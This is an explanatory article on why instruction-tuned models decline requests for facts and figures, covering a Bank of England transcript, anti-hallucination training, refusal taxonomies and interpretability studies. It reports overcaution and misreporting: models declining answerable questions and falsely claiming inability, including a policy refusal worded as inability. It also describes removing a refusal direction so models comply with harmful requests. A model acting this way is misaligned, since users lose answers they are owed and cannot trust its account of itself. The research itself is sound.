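# Refusal and Reticence in Instruction-Tuned Models Asked for Specific Facts and Figures

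## What happens when a model is asked for a figure?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the preceding text. Most people use instruction-tuned versions, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have been trained further to answer questions and follow requests. Users often ask them for exact facts, such as a date, a population, or a country's inflation rate last year. The model often returns the right number, sometimes a wrong one, and sometimes only a statement that it cannot supply one. A response that withholds the requested fact is a decline, whatever the reason. Declines matter to anyone testing which facts a model has learned, because a model can produce the same sentence whether it lacks a figure or has it but does not give it.

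### A transcript from the Bank of England

A good example is in the appendix of *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025), a working paper by three Bank of England economists. They wanted to know whether GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, could stand in for British households in a survey about inflation. For this they needed a model with no training data from the price surge of 2022. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ran up to September 2021, and to check that, the economists asked it thirteen questions, each in a new chat so that no answer could affect the next. The printed answers date from 1 December 2025, and the economists report that they had been stable over time. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and newer models may well respond differently, but it is useful here because it shows the problem so clearly.

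Four of the questions did not ask for an inflation rate. The first was whether the model knew the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey. The model described the survey but gave no results because, it said, it had no real-time data. When asked for the latest survey data it had, it named the May 2021 release. It dated the start of the "Russian special military operation" in Ukraine, the Kremlin's name for the invasion of February 2022, to the annexation of Crimea in February 2014, roughly as one would expect from a model with no text from 2022. The economists also asked for the latest event it could recall. The model replied that it could not recall specific events and that its knowledge ran up to September 2021.

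The other nine questions were about UK inflation. Their headline measure is CPIH, the consumer price index that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs.

| What the economists asked for | Invitation to guess? | What the model returned |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, food, energy and restaurant price inflation in February 2023 (four questions) | Yes | Four declines, no guess |
| The latest headline rate it recalled | No | 2.0% for July 2021, which the economists marked wrong |
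| Headline inflation in February 2021 | No | 0.7%, which they marked correct |
| Food, energy and restaurant price inflation in February 2021 (three questions) | Yes | Three declines, no guess |

The official statistics support both marks. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2021) put CPIH inflation at 0.7% in the year to February 2021 and 2.1% in the year to July, so the model's July answer was off by 0.1 percentage points. Sheen (2021), in *Technical 'bluff' sees UK 12-month inflation dip in July*, reported that the narrower CPI, which leaves out owner-occupiers' housing costs, rose by 2% in the year to July. The model may have given the CPI figure by mistake, or it may have guessed and come close, but one answer isn't enough to tell which.

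The three declines about February 2021 are the odd ones, because ONS published that month's data on 24 March 2021, about six months before the model's training data end. The model could therefore have learned the figures without real-time access. Yet all three replies cited the lack of real-time data and added that the model had no ability to "recall specific information". That is false as a general description of what the model can do, since the same model had produced the headline rate for that month in a separate chat.

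The transcript does not show that the model had learned the food, energy and restaurant rates and withheld them. The headline rate comes first in the ONS bulletin, but the 12-month rates for food, energy and restaurants are in the data tables, not the running text. The headline rate could easily have appeared many times in the model's training data, and the others hardly ever.

The economists also worded the questions differently, adding "If not, make a guess" to the three component questions but not to the headline one. Across the nine inflation questions, the model declined to answer every one that invited a guess and gave a number for all the others. The February 2021 questions differed in both topic and wording, so the answers don't show which mattered. Asking the headline question with the invitation and the food question without it would have helped a good deal to separate the two.

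The invitation to guess also makes the declines stranger, since a guess needs no stored figure. The text of the ONS bulletin states that food prices pulled the headline rate down for the fourth month in a row, and anyone who had read that much could have guessed "a little below zero". The model gave no estimate in any of its seven responses. Missing knowledge may explain why it had no exact figure to give, but not why it ignored an instruction to guess.

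### How training turns a text predictor into an assistant

Eleven of the thirteen replies contain the phrase "As an AI language model" and a disclaimer about real-time data or information, but two of those eleven still answer the question. The phrase looks like a reflex, and understanding where such a reflex could come from requires a rough knowledge of how developers build these models.

The first and largest stage is pre-training. The developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next fragment more likely. The model learns facts as a by-product. If many documents state that UK prices rose by 0.7% in the year to February 2021, the adjustments make "0.7%" a likely continuation of sentences that begin that way.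 The model contains no table of inflation rates that anyone could consult.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, including a question. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026), the later edition of the same paper, describes putting its survey question to one such model, OPT-6.7b. The model might respond with a long underscore, repeat the question or give several answers at once, and the results changed with something as small as a blank space after the word "Answer:". In one sample it commented on an answer option with "I think it's a typo". A base model can produce the words "I don't know" if the text before them makes them likely, but it has not been trained to decline.

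Instruction tuning shapes how a model responds to requests. Developers continue its training on example requests paired with the kind of response they want, until it learns to answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. In its common form, people compare responses to the same request, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. Hardly anyone wrote "As an AI language model, I don't have real-time data" before such systems existed, so the phrase almost certainly comes from these later stages of training. Developers can also deliberately include "I don't know" answers in the training examples.

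Even after training, whether a model declines to give a figure depends on what surrounds the question. In a plain chat, GPT-3.5-turbo would not even guess at inflation for February 2023. The Bank of England's main experiment gave the same model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the service's operator places before the user's message, often out of the user's sight. The system prompt assigned the model the role of a particular person, and the message then listed ranges of inflation and asked for one option with no explanation. With its randomness setting at zero, the model returned a valid choice for every simulated respondent. When Anesti and colleagues removed all price information from the February 2023 version, its choices averaged about 3.2%, while the real rate was 9.2%. The role, the answer list and the instruction all changed at once, so the difference can't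 be attributed to the system prompt alone, but it shows how much the format matters.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Developers usually publish this date, but it is less exact than it sounds. Later training can add newer information. Anesti and colleagues found that when OpenAI's models were given no price information, the inflation rates they chose rose by about three percentage points per year of release date. The trend seemed to include models that shared the September 2021 cutoff, and the economists suspect that reinforcement learning introduced information from later years. A model's knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated US economic facts and found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023,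 did no better than chance on facts after mid-2021.

### The possible responses

Suppose a user asks what CPIH inflation was in February 2021. The first response below gives the gist of GPT-3.5-turbo's reply in the transcript, and the others are invented.

| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | "It was 0.7%." |
| Wrong | "It was 0.4%." |
| Rounded or hedged | "It was low, probably somewhere under 1%." |
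| Ability decline | "I do not have that figure." |
| Policy refusal | "I am not allowed to quote economic statistics in this service." |
| Referral to a source | "The Office for National Statistics publishes that rate every month." |

The wrong answer in the table is the CPI rate for the same month, a mistake a person could easily make too. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination, and much of the training that makes models decline to answer is meant to prevent hallucinations.

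An ability decline is a statement that the model cannot answer. In a policy refusal, the model withholds the answer because its developer trained it to or because an instruction in the system prompt forbids it, and the refusal includes no claim about ability. The difference matters because an ability decline can be false, and some of those in the transcript were at least badly worded. A referral may include no claim about the model, but if it comes without the figure, the user is no better off than after any other decline.

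Real responses mix these kinds. All seven declines on inflation in the transcript combine an ability decline with a referral, usually to "official sources". The wrong figure for July 2021 had a disclaimer before it and a referral after it, so a careless reader, or a program that searches for "I don't have", could classify the response as a decline even though it gives a definite number.

The rounded answer "under 1%" is true and is enough for some purposes, but the user asked for a rate to one decimal place. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a study of factual recall by researchers at Google and the Technion, uses the label "partially" for answers that are correct at a different level of detail. It groups unattempted answers under "other" with those the grader could not verify.

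### What can lie behind a decline

A decline can come from a model in any of three states, and the user sees much the same sentence each time.

The model may not have stored the figure, perhaps because the training text never contained it or contained it too rarely for pre-training to leave a usable trace. This is almost certainly true of the February 2023 rates, since GPT-3.5-turbo's main training data end well before that month and the model could have learned the rates only if they leaked in through later training. When the figure is not stored, an ability decline is accurate.

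A model may also have stored the figure but fail to recall it. For example, Calderon and colleagues note that a model might be able to state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. They compare missing facts to empty shelves and unreachable ones to lost keys. They consider a fact encoded if the model can complete it in a context like the text it learned from. Recall fails when the model tries to answer a direct question about an encoded fact and does not produce it. If the model then declines to answer, its reply fairly reflects that one attempt, but a tester would be wrong to conclude that the model never learned the fact.

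In the third state, the model can recall the figure and would give it correctly if made to answer, but a trained habit or an instruction leads it to decline. This is reticence, a term that also covers giving a deliberately vague answer when an exact one was available. The gap between what models say they don't know and what they can answer seems to have persisted since GPT-3.5-turbo. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5, a much newer model, picked the right value for 61% of the facts it had marked as unknown, compared with about 27% expected by chance. However, the test was multiple-choice, and picking a number from a list is easier than producing it.

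The kind of decline does not reveal which state the model is in. An operator can forbid a model to quote a figure that it never learned, so even a model that refuses on policy grounds may not have the figure. The published transcript on UK food price inflation in February 2021 is consistent with all three states, and its wording does little to distinguish them. When the model declined to give the 2023 figure, which it almost certainly lacked, it said it could not browse the internet, whereas for 2021 it said it could not recall. But the economists had asked "Do you know" about 2023 and "Do you recall" about 2021, so the model may only have been repeating their verb.

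## Why does training teach models to decline?

A model learns to decline largely by imitation. In some of the example conversations that developers use for instruction tuning, the assistant declines, and the model learns to respond similarly to similar questions. Researchers have since added methods that teach a model to decline when it would otherwise get the answer wrong. These methods reduce wrong answers but also produce a good deal of reticence.

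### Declines in the training data

Most commercial developers keep their training conversations private, so outside researchers have to study declines in public collections. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues searched six of these. They started with a few known declines, used software to find the responses closest to them in meaning, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the search. They found 8,650 examples.

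More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of the public's conversations with existing chatbots. Several hundred more came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. A developer who trains on this material teaches a new model to decline as older models did, which is probably one way "As an AI language model" spread so widely.

The researchers sorted the declines into a "cannot" family, where the assistant lacks something it needs for the task, and a "should not" family, where the task would break a rule. They divided both families further, and four of the "cannot" categories concern missing information. The inflation questions in the table are invented for comparison.

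| Category | Why the answer is missing | Example from the paper | Similar question about inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | The event came after the training data | The winner of the 2025 World Series, for a model last updated in 2023 | Last month's rate |
| Unknown information | Nobody knows | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes | The rate ten years from now |
| Training data limits | The fact was available, but the training data did not include it | The exact model number of a certain 2016 MacBook Pro | Restaurant prices in one month of 2021 |
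| Missing context | The user left something out | The nearest restaurant, with no location given | "What's the inflation rate?", with no country or date |

These categories sort refusals by the reason for declining, but the reason a model gives can be wrong. When GPT-3.5-turbo declined to give UK food inflation for February 2021, it cited a lack of real-time data, which would place the reply under "knowledge cutoff". But that month fell before the cutoff, so "training data limits" would fit better. If the model had stored the figure but failed to recall it, neither label would be right. The taxonomy has no category for that, and an annotator who sees only the conversation couldn't identify such a case even if it did.

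Even the stated reasons proved hard to classify. Von Recum and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suggest labels for each decline, and one of eight people checked and corrected them. About a quarter of the examples received two labels. The researchers then gave 501 examples to four annotators, who saw neither GPT-4o's labels nor one another's. Each annotator's agreement with the majority was between about 0.5 and 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had picked these examples for variety, which made the task harder, but they also point out that many declines are a single short sentence that gives no reason. GPT-4o's labels matched the human majority on 51% of the examples, against about 6% expected by chance.

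The collection is a poor guide to how often each kind of decline occurs in training data. A few common categories account for most of the labels, but the search was for responses similar to known examples, so it would tend to find more of the same kinds. Declines had also been deliberately filtered out of some of the public datasets. Declines that follow a system prompt are scarce in the collection because most public datasets contain no system prompts.

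### Turning wrong answers into "I don't know"

Imitation teaches a model what a decline looks like, but not which facts it lacks. Developers can't use the same "I don't know" labels for every model, because a question that is hard for one may be easy for another. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) therefore used the model's own mistakes to choose which questions to label. They argued that ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to guess, because every training question comes with a confident answer whether or not the model learned the fact in pre-training.

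Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
2. Compare its answers with the correct ones. Questions it answered correctly go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Write a training example for each question. It contains the question, the correct answer and a check on whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The check ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
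4. Train the model on both sets together.

If a model is asked for UK CPIH inflation in February 2021 and answers 0.4%, the rate on the narrower CPI, the training example gives the correct CPIH rate, 0.7%, followed by "I am unsure". The model is still trained on the correct answer, so it learns to attach a warning rather than to decline. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty. This variant does train a model to decline, and later researchers adopted it, usually with "I don't know" as the replacement.

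The 2023 experiments used three small models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence and scored the model on how highly the correct ones ranked. R-Tuning beat ordinary tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest model's biggest gain, from 51.9 to 68.9 out of 100, was on exam questions from subjects it had trained on. When the researchers trained models on five datasets together, the benefit carried over to a sixth the models had not seen. This suggests that the models had learned something about their own uncertainty, and not just memorized which questions were difficult.

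The weak point is sorting questions into certain and uncertain sets by a single answer, because one wrong answer is little evidence that the model never learned the fact. The model may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. In that case, training teaches it to report uncertainty about something it has stored. The opposite error also occurs, since a model that guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and those questions will be sorted as "certain".

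Zhang and colleagues tested a second way of sorting questions that needs no answer key. They asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and measured how much the answers varied by their entropy, *u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, two answers with five attempts each give 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.3. The researchers put the half of the questions with the highest entropy in the uncertain set, and the scores generally improved. Asking ten times makes it less likely that one unlucky attempt will count as ignorance. But a wrong figure repeated ten times also has an entropy of 0, so the method treats it as certain.

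### How a model learns to decline too much

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and trained it on the result. The model's share of right answers on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, fell from 45% to 29% because it was now declining questions it could have answered, a problem called over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to two conflicts in the training examples.

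They call the first one static conflict. A model's hidden states for two questions can be nearly identical even though it is trained to respond to them differently. In an example from Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), the conference version of the paper, the model answers "Chicago" both when asked which city has O'Hare airport and when asked about Chicago Rockford airport. The first answer is right and stays in the training data. The second is wrong, because the expected answer is Rockford, so "I don't know" replaces it. The model now has to answer one question and decline a very similar one, and it may end up declining both.

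Economic figures seem especially exposed to this. "UK inflation in February 2021" and "UK inflation in March 2021" differ by one word, and a model might well recall one rate but not the other. None of these papers tested such pairs, but if the same mechanism applies, training a model to decline for months it can't recall would also make it decline for months it can.

Dynamic conflict arises because the developer sorts the questions before training starts, but training changes which ones the model can answer. The paper's example is the number of Scottish league teams whose names end in "United". The initial model wrongly answers "one", so the training example becomes "I don't know". Partway through training, the model would have correctly answered "three", but the example still trains it to decline.

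To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, on questions that it already answered well. They then retested it on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, where it had given the right option a probability below one half. The probability rose for 69% of these questions, but many of the answers may have stayed wrong, since even a rise from 10% to 15% would count. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, performance improved on only 12% to 23% of the questions that it had mostly failed, depending on how many examples the training included.

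Their remedy, CRaFT, drops failed questions on which the model improves during the brief training, since the model could learn to answer them. From the rest, it keeps the questions the model answers correctly and most consistently, along with the failed questions on which its answers vary most. It labels those failed questions "I don't know". This leaves fewer cases where one example teaches the model to answer a question and another teaches it to decline a nearly identical one.

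The results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA show what each kind of training did:

| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| No extra training, but an instruction to reply "I don't know" when it did not know | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary tuning on questions and answers | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |
| "I don't know" in place of every kind of failure | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
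| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT cut wrong answers by two thirds, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 23 percentage points. Some of that loss came from tuning itself, because ordinary tuning also lowered the share by nearly 12 points. But much of it must be over-refusal. Even if the original model had correctly answered every question that the CRaFT model got wrong, at least 12% of all the questions would be ones that the original got right and the CRaFT model declined. Those questions make up more than a quarter of the CRaFT model's declines.

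These numbers also don't clearly show that CRaFT reduced over-refusal compared with the older method. Across two models and four test sets, it gave fewer wrong answers in seven of eight comparisons, but also fewer right answers in seven of eight. Zhu and colleagues count this as progress because their score is the percentage of right answers minus a penalty for wrong ones. The penalty per wrong answer is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. Llama-3-8B began with about two right answers for every wrong one on MMLU, so each wrong answer there cancelled out about two right ones. CRaFT scored 34 and the older method 20, even though CRaFT declined 37% of the questions and the older method about 15%. That scoring might suit a user who badly wants to avoid wrong figures, but not someone testing what the model had learned, because the model would now decline many more questions it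 could answer correctly.

Both methods used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one, which by itself could push a model towards declining.

### From sorted examples to rewards

R-Tuning (2023) and CRaFT (2024) used models that are small and old by today's standards. Their idea is still in use, but researchers have since studied more realistic settings and other kinds of training.

One such setting is a chatbot that searches for documents before answering. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models on English questions and Alibaba's Qwen models on Chinese ones. They first asked each question repeatedly without documents to find out which ones a model could answer, then added ten irrelevant documents. The models began to decline questions they could answer without the documents, and their accuracy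 fell on the questions they had answered most reliably. Irrelevant search results can therefore cause an ability decline even when the model has stored the figure.

R-Tuning made this over-refusal worse. Zhou and colleagues had more success when the training examples contained both useful and useless documents, and the model had to decline only if neither its own knowledge nor the documents supplied the answer. They warn, however, that declining more appropriately did not always lead to better calibration or more correct responses overall.

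Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and learns from their automatic scores instead of from fixed examples. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored responses to short factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a decline 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, with a small deduction for a response that the scoring program couldn't read. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average, so declining earns more on average only when *p* is below 10%.

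That is a low threshold for answering, and it worked well on TriviaQA. With one version of the training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, went from 66% wrong answers to 19%, while right answers rose from 34% to 41%. The training data included other TriviaQA questions, so the model was tested on a familiar kind of question. On SimpleQA, a set of short and mostly obscure factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 5%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. The model's chance of being right on a typical SimpleQA question is so small that the reward encourages it to decline nearly everything. As a result, it also stops giving most of the few right answers it could give before.

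Wang and colleagues tracked the order of these changes in another model, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. Wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, while right answers hardly changed and began to rise only afterwards. The model learned to decline much faster than it learned to answer correctly. Stopping training early would therefore produce a model that makes fewer mistakes but is not much better at finding the answer.

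After training, developers can also adjust how often a model declines. If the model has learned to produce a special marker before every decline, the developer can set how probable that marker must be for the model to decline. Changing this threshold changes the rate of declines but not the facts stored in the model, so two services could run the same model and decline at quite different rates.

### Declining only when told to

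However, training may not give a model a general habit of declining when it has no answer. In an experiment from the same December 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a set of prompts, only half of which included an explicit instruction to respond "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every prompt for the test, accuracy on the unanswerable questions dropped to zero, meaning the model declined none of them.

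The researchers conclude that the model's ability to decline depended on the instruction, and they advise developers to include one in the system prompt. The result is striking, but I would not generalize far from it. Their account of the experiment is a few sentences long and does not name the model. Because the instruction appeared in only half the prompts, the model may have learned to treat it as the signal to decline. Unanswerable questions, such as a maths problem missing a necessary number, also differ from questions about published figures that the model does not know.

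Models differ a good deal in whether they need an instruction before they decline. GPT-3.5-turbo declined the Bank of England's questions without one. Llama-3-8B never declined a TriviaQA question under the ordinary prompt, but it declined a quarter of them when the prompt included one more sentence. A tester who reports a rate of declines therefore needs to report the exact prompt as well.

### What developers ask of an unsure model

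OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document that sets out how their models should behave, and neither document treats declining as the automatic response to doubt. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

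By this ranking, a model that can truthfully put February 2021 food inflation at "a little below zero" should do so rather than decline. But when a hedged answer has an even chance of being right, whether to risk it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one, which the ranking doesn't show. A training reward has to assign numbers to these outcomes, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave 0.1 points for a decline, and different numbers will produce different habits.

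The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says Claude should be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should acknowledge when it does not know something. It also treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, and says Claude should not deliberately give a weaker answer while implying that it is the best available. A false "I do not have that figure" would fall short of these standards, even though it looks modest.

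Documents like these state what a developer wants, and training may not achieve it. Outsiders also have trouble checking how developers apply them. Von Recum and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had published a simplified content policy for research, but not its full production policy or the training data for its commercial models.

### Public facts that chatbots withhold

The declines discussed so far have mostly been "cannot" refusals. A policy refusal, or "should not" refusal, can hide a fact that the model almost certainly has. The "should not" categories include privacy, copyright and dangerous information. The category closest to ordinary facts and figures is what von Recum and colleagues call chain of command, where the assistant follows a developer's rule over a user's request. Their example is a library assistant told not to print the full text of books.

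Elections are a well-known case. In December 2023, Google announced limits on the election questions its chatbot would answer. In June 2024, WIRED reported that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not say who had won the 2020 US presidential election, while several competitors named Joe Biden. The result was probably among the most common facts in the training data of that period. Gemini's standard reply suggested a Google search and said that it was still learning how to answer the question, which made Google's policy decision read as if the model were unable to answer.

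Chinese chatbots decline for a different reason. Rules that took effect in China in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers there restrict what their products say about politics. When journalists asked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 what happened at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, it replied that the question was beyond its scope. It did answer questions about Taiwan, but it presented the Chinese government's position as settled fact. A test that counts only refusals would miss this second kind of restriction.

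Some users also saw DeepSeek's app begin an answer on a sensitive subject and then replace it with a refusal. A separate filter probably did this, checking the text as the model produced it. If so, the model itself did not decline, and anyone who tests it only through the app is partly measuring the filter.

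## What happens inside a model when it declines?

A refusal can come from a separate filter or from the model itself. When it comes from the model, researchers who have the model's parameters can look for the cause in its computation. Their experiments suggest that detecting a problem with a question and declining to answer it are partly separate processes, and that a model can do either without the other.

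### Directions and features

A model passes each fragment of text through a stack of layers. At every layer the fragment has a hidden state, usually a list of several thousand numbers. A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. They treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions.

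The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. Researchers run the model on two groups of questions, such as those it declines and those it answers, and average the hidden states in each group. The direction is the difference, *r* = μ(declined) − μ(answered). A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along *r*. A common measure of how well the score separates the two groups is the AUC, the chance that a random question from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

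Even a perfect score does not show that the model uses the direction. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of *r* to the hidden state while the model is running, which they call steering, or remove the part of the hidden state that lies along *r*. They then see whether the response changes.

A feature is usually also a direction, but software finds it without comparing labelled groups. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a very large set of directions and can approximate any one hidden state by combining a few of them. Researchers read the passages where a direction is active and give it a label such as "unfamiliar name". The label is their interpretation and can be wrong.

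### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used features to trace one kind of decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features, traced which features strengthened or weakened others, and checked the results by changing those features in the original model.

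The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. The reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers traced the start of the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These get part of their input from features that are generally active in conversations between a user and an assistant, whatever the question, which suggests that declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names also helped activate the "can't answer" group.

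When the question was about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". His name activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. On this account, Haiku declines by default and answers when something familiar in the question switches that default off.

Declining by default seems to be specific to the assistant role. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

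Most of the interventions fitted the account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they turned those features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes responded with words like "Underspecified". The second intervention could therefore make Haiku reticent without changing its parameters or any facts stored in them.

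A model can recognise a name without recalling the requested fact about it, and this can lead to a false answer. When the researchers asked Haiku for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly, and were apparently strong enough to keep Haiku from declining. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, it declined. None of them was active for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, and Haiku declined without intervention.

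This is only part of the mechanism. Turning up the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline, and for the interventions that worked, the researchers had to raise features well above their natural levels. They also chose their examples from the cases where their method succeeded, and they say it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

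An ordinary instruction can also strengthen the tendency to decline. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that telling the model to role-play as a child raised the activity of an "I don't know" feature on a question that the model could normally answer.

### Earlier work on entity recognition

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. A small change to a name could change which feature was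 active. The "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan".

The researchers found these features in base models and then tested them on the instruction-tuned versions. They used a list of stock phrases to count declines that cited a lack of information or access. One of the phrases, "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information", is very close to GPT-3.5-turbo's replies about inflation. Steering the smaller Gemma with the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing the feature's direction from its parameters made declines much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The steering vector was also large, about twice as long as the hidden state it was added to.

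Another of their results suggests that the signal that leads to a decline also interferes with recall. To answer a question about a player, the model's later layers have to fetch facts from the position of the player's name, through a mechanism called attention. Steering with the "unknown" feature weakened that attention even when the name was well known. So a model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may decline, and may also be less likely to produce the fact if it has to answer.

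### Is there one kind of refusal inside the model?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied policy refusals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests to find a "refusal direction". Chat models refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test, but removing this direction made them comply with many. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

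The same direction does not fully explain ability declines. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Safety and content-policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing capabilities or unclear questions formed another. This is close to the split between "should not" and "cannot" that von Recum and colleagues drew from the text of refusals alone. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the "cannot" categories.

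Adding almost any of the 11 directions, however, made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, including the reason a model gave for declining the same harmless request. Directions from the "cannot" categories tended to produce replies about impossibility or confusion, while others produced moral objections or professional disclaimers.

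### Refusals in base models

Instruction tuning does not create refusal from nothing, because base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

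In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction transferred from the chat version to the base version. Adding it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals. In LLaMA 1 7B, an early Meta model, adding a refusal direction induced refusals in the base model, but removing it did not stop them. The direction from the base model's own hidden states often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", made on the grounds that the model does not understand the request or is not capable of it.

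LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, so it almost certainly learned to refuse without examples of chatbot refusals or other artificial text. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and may have learned to refuse from such text in their pre-training data rather than from ordinary writing. In a follow-up test reported in the comments under the post, Pythia 12B, another base model, refused only 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a chat between a user and an AI assistant, though its output was often nonsense.

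Instruction tuning makes refusals far more common and more fluent, but it does not necessarily create them from scratch. How much it adds seems to vary by model. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they built their dictionaries from pre-training text alone. They suggest that pre-training teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm and that later training connects these to refusal.

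The base-model experiment was about harmful requests, not missing facts. For missing facts, the best evidence is that Ferrando and colleagues used a base model's familiarity features to control whether its chat version declined to answer. Pre-training apparently produces a signal for familiar names, which later training can connect to a sentence like "I do not have that information".

### When a model registers the problem but answers anyway

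The connection between recognizing that a question is unanswerable and declining to answer it can be weak. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that no one can answer because they break a formal rule. Examples included the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and a Python command that causes an error. Models often gave a definite answer anyway, such as 0 for the cotangent. Du and Hu investigated whether the models failed to detect the problem or detected it but failed to act on it.

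Researchers tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and code. For each model, they took the hidden states from before the response began and removed the 100 strongest patterns of variation among answerable questions, which mostly reflect topic and format. They then calculated the average difference between the remaining hidden states for impossible and answerable questions. This single direction separated the two groups with a mean AUC of 0.939, and no model scored below 0.84 in either subject. The hidden states therefore contained a usable sign that a question was impossible before the model produced any words.

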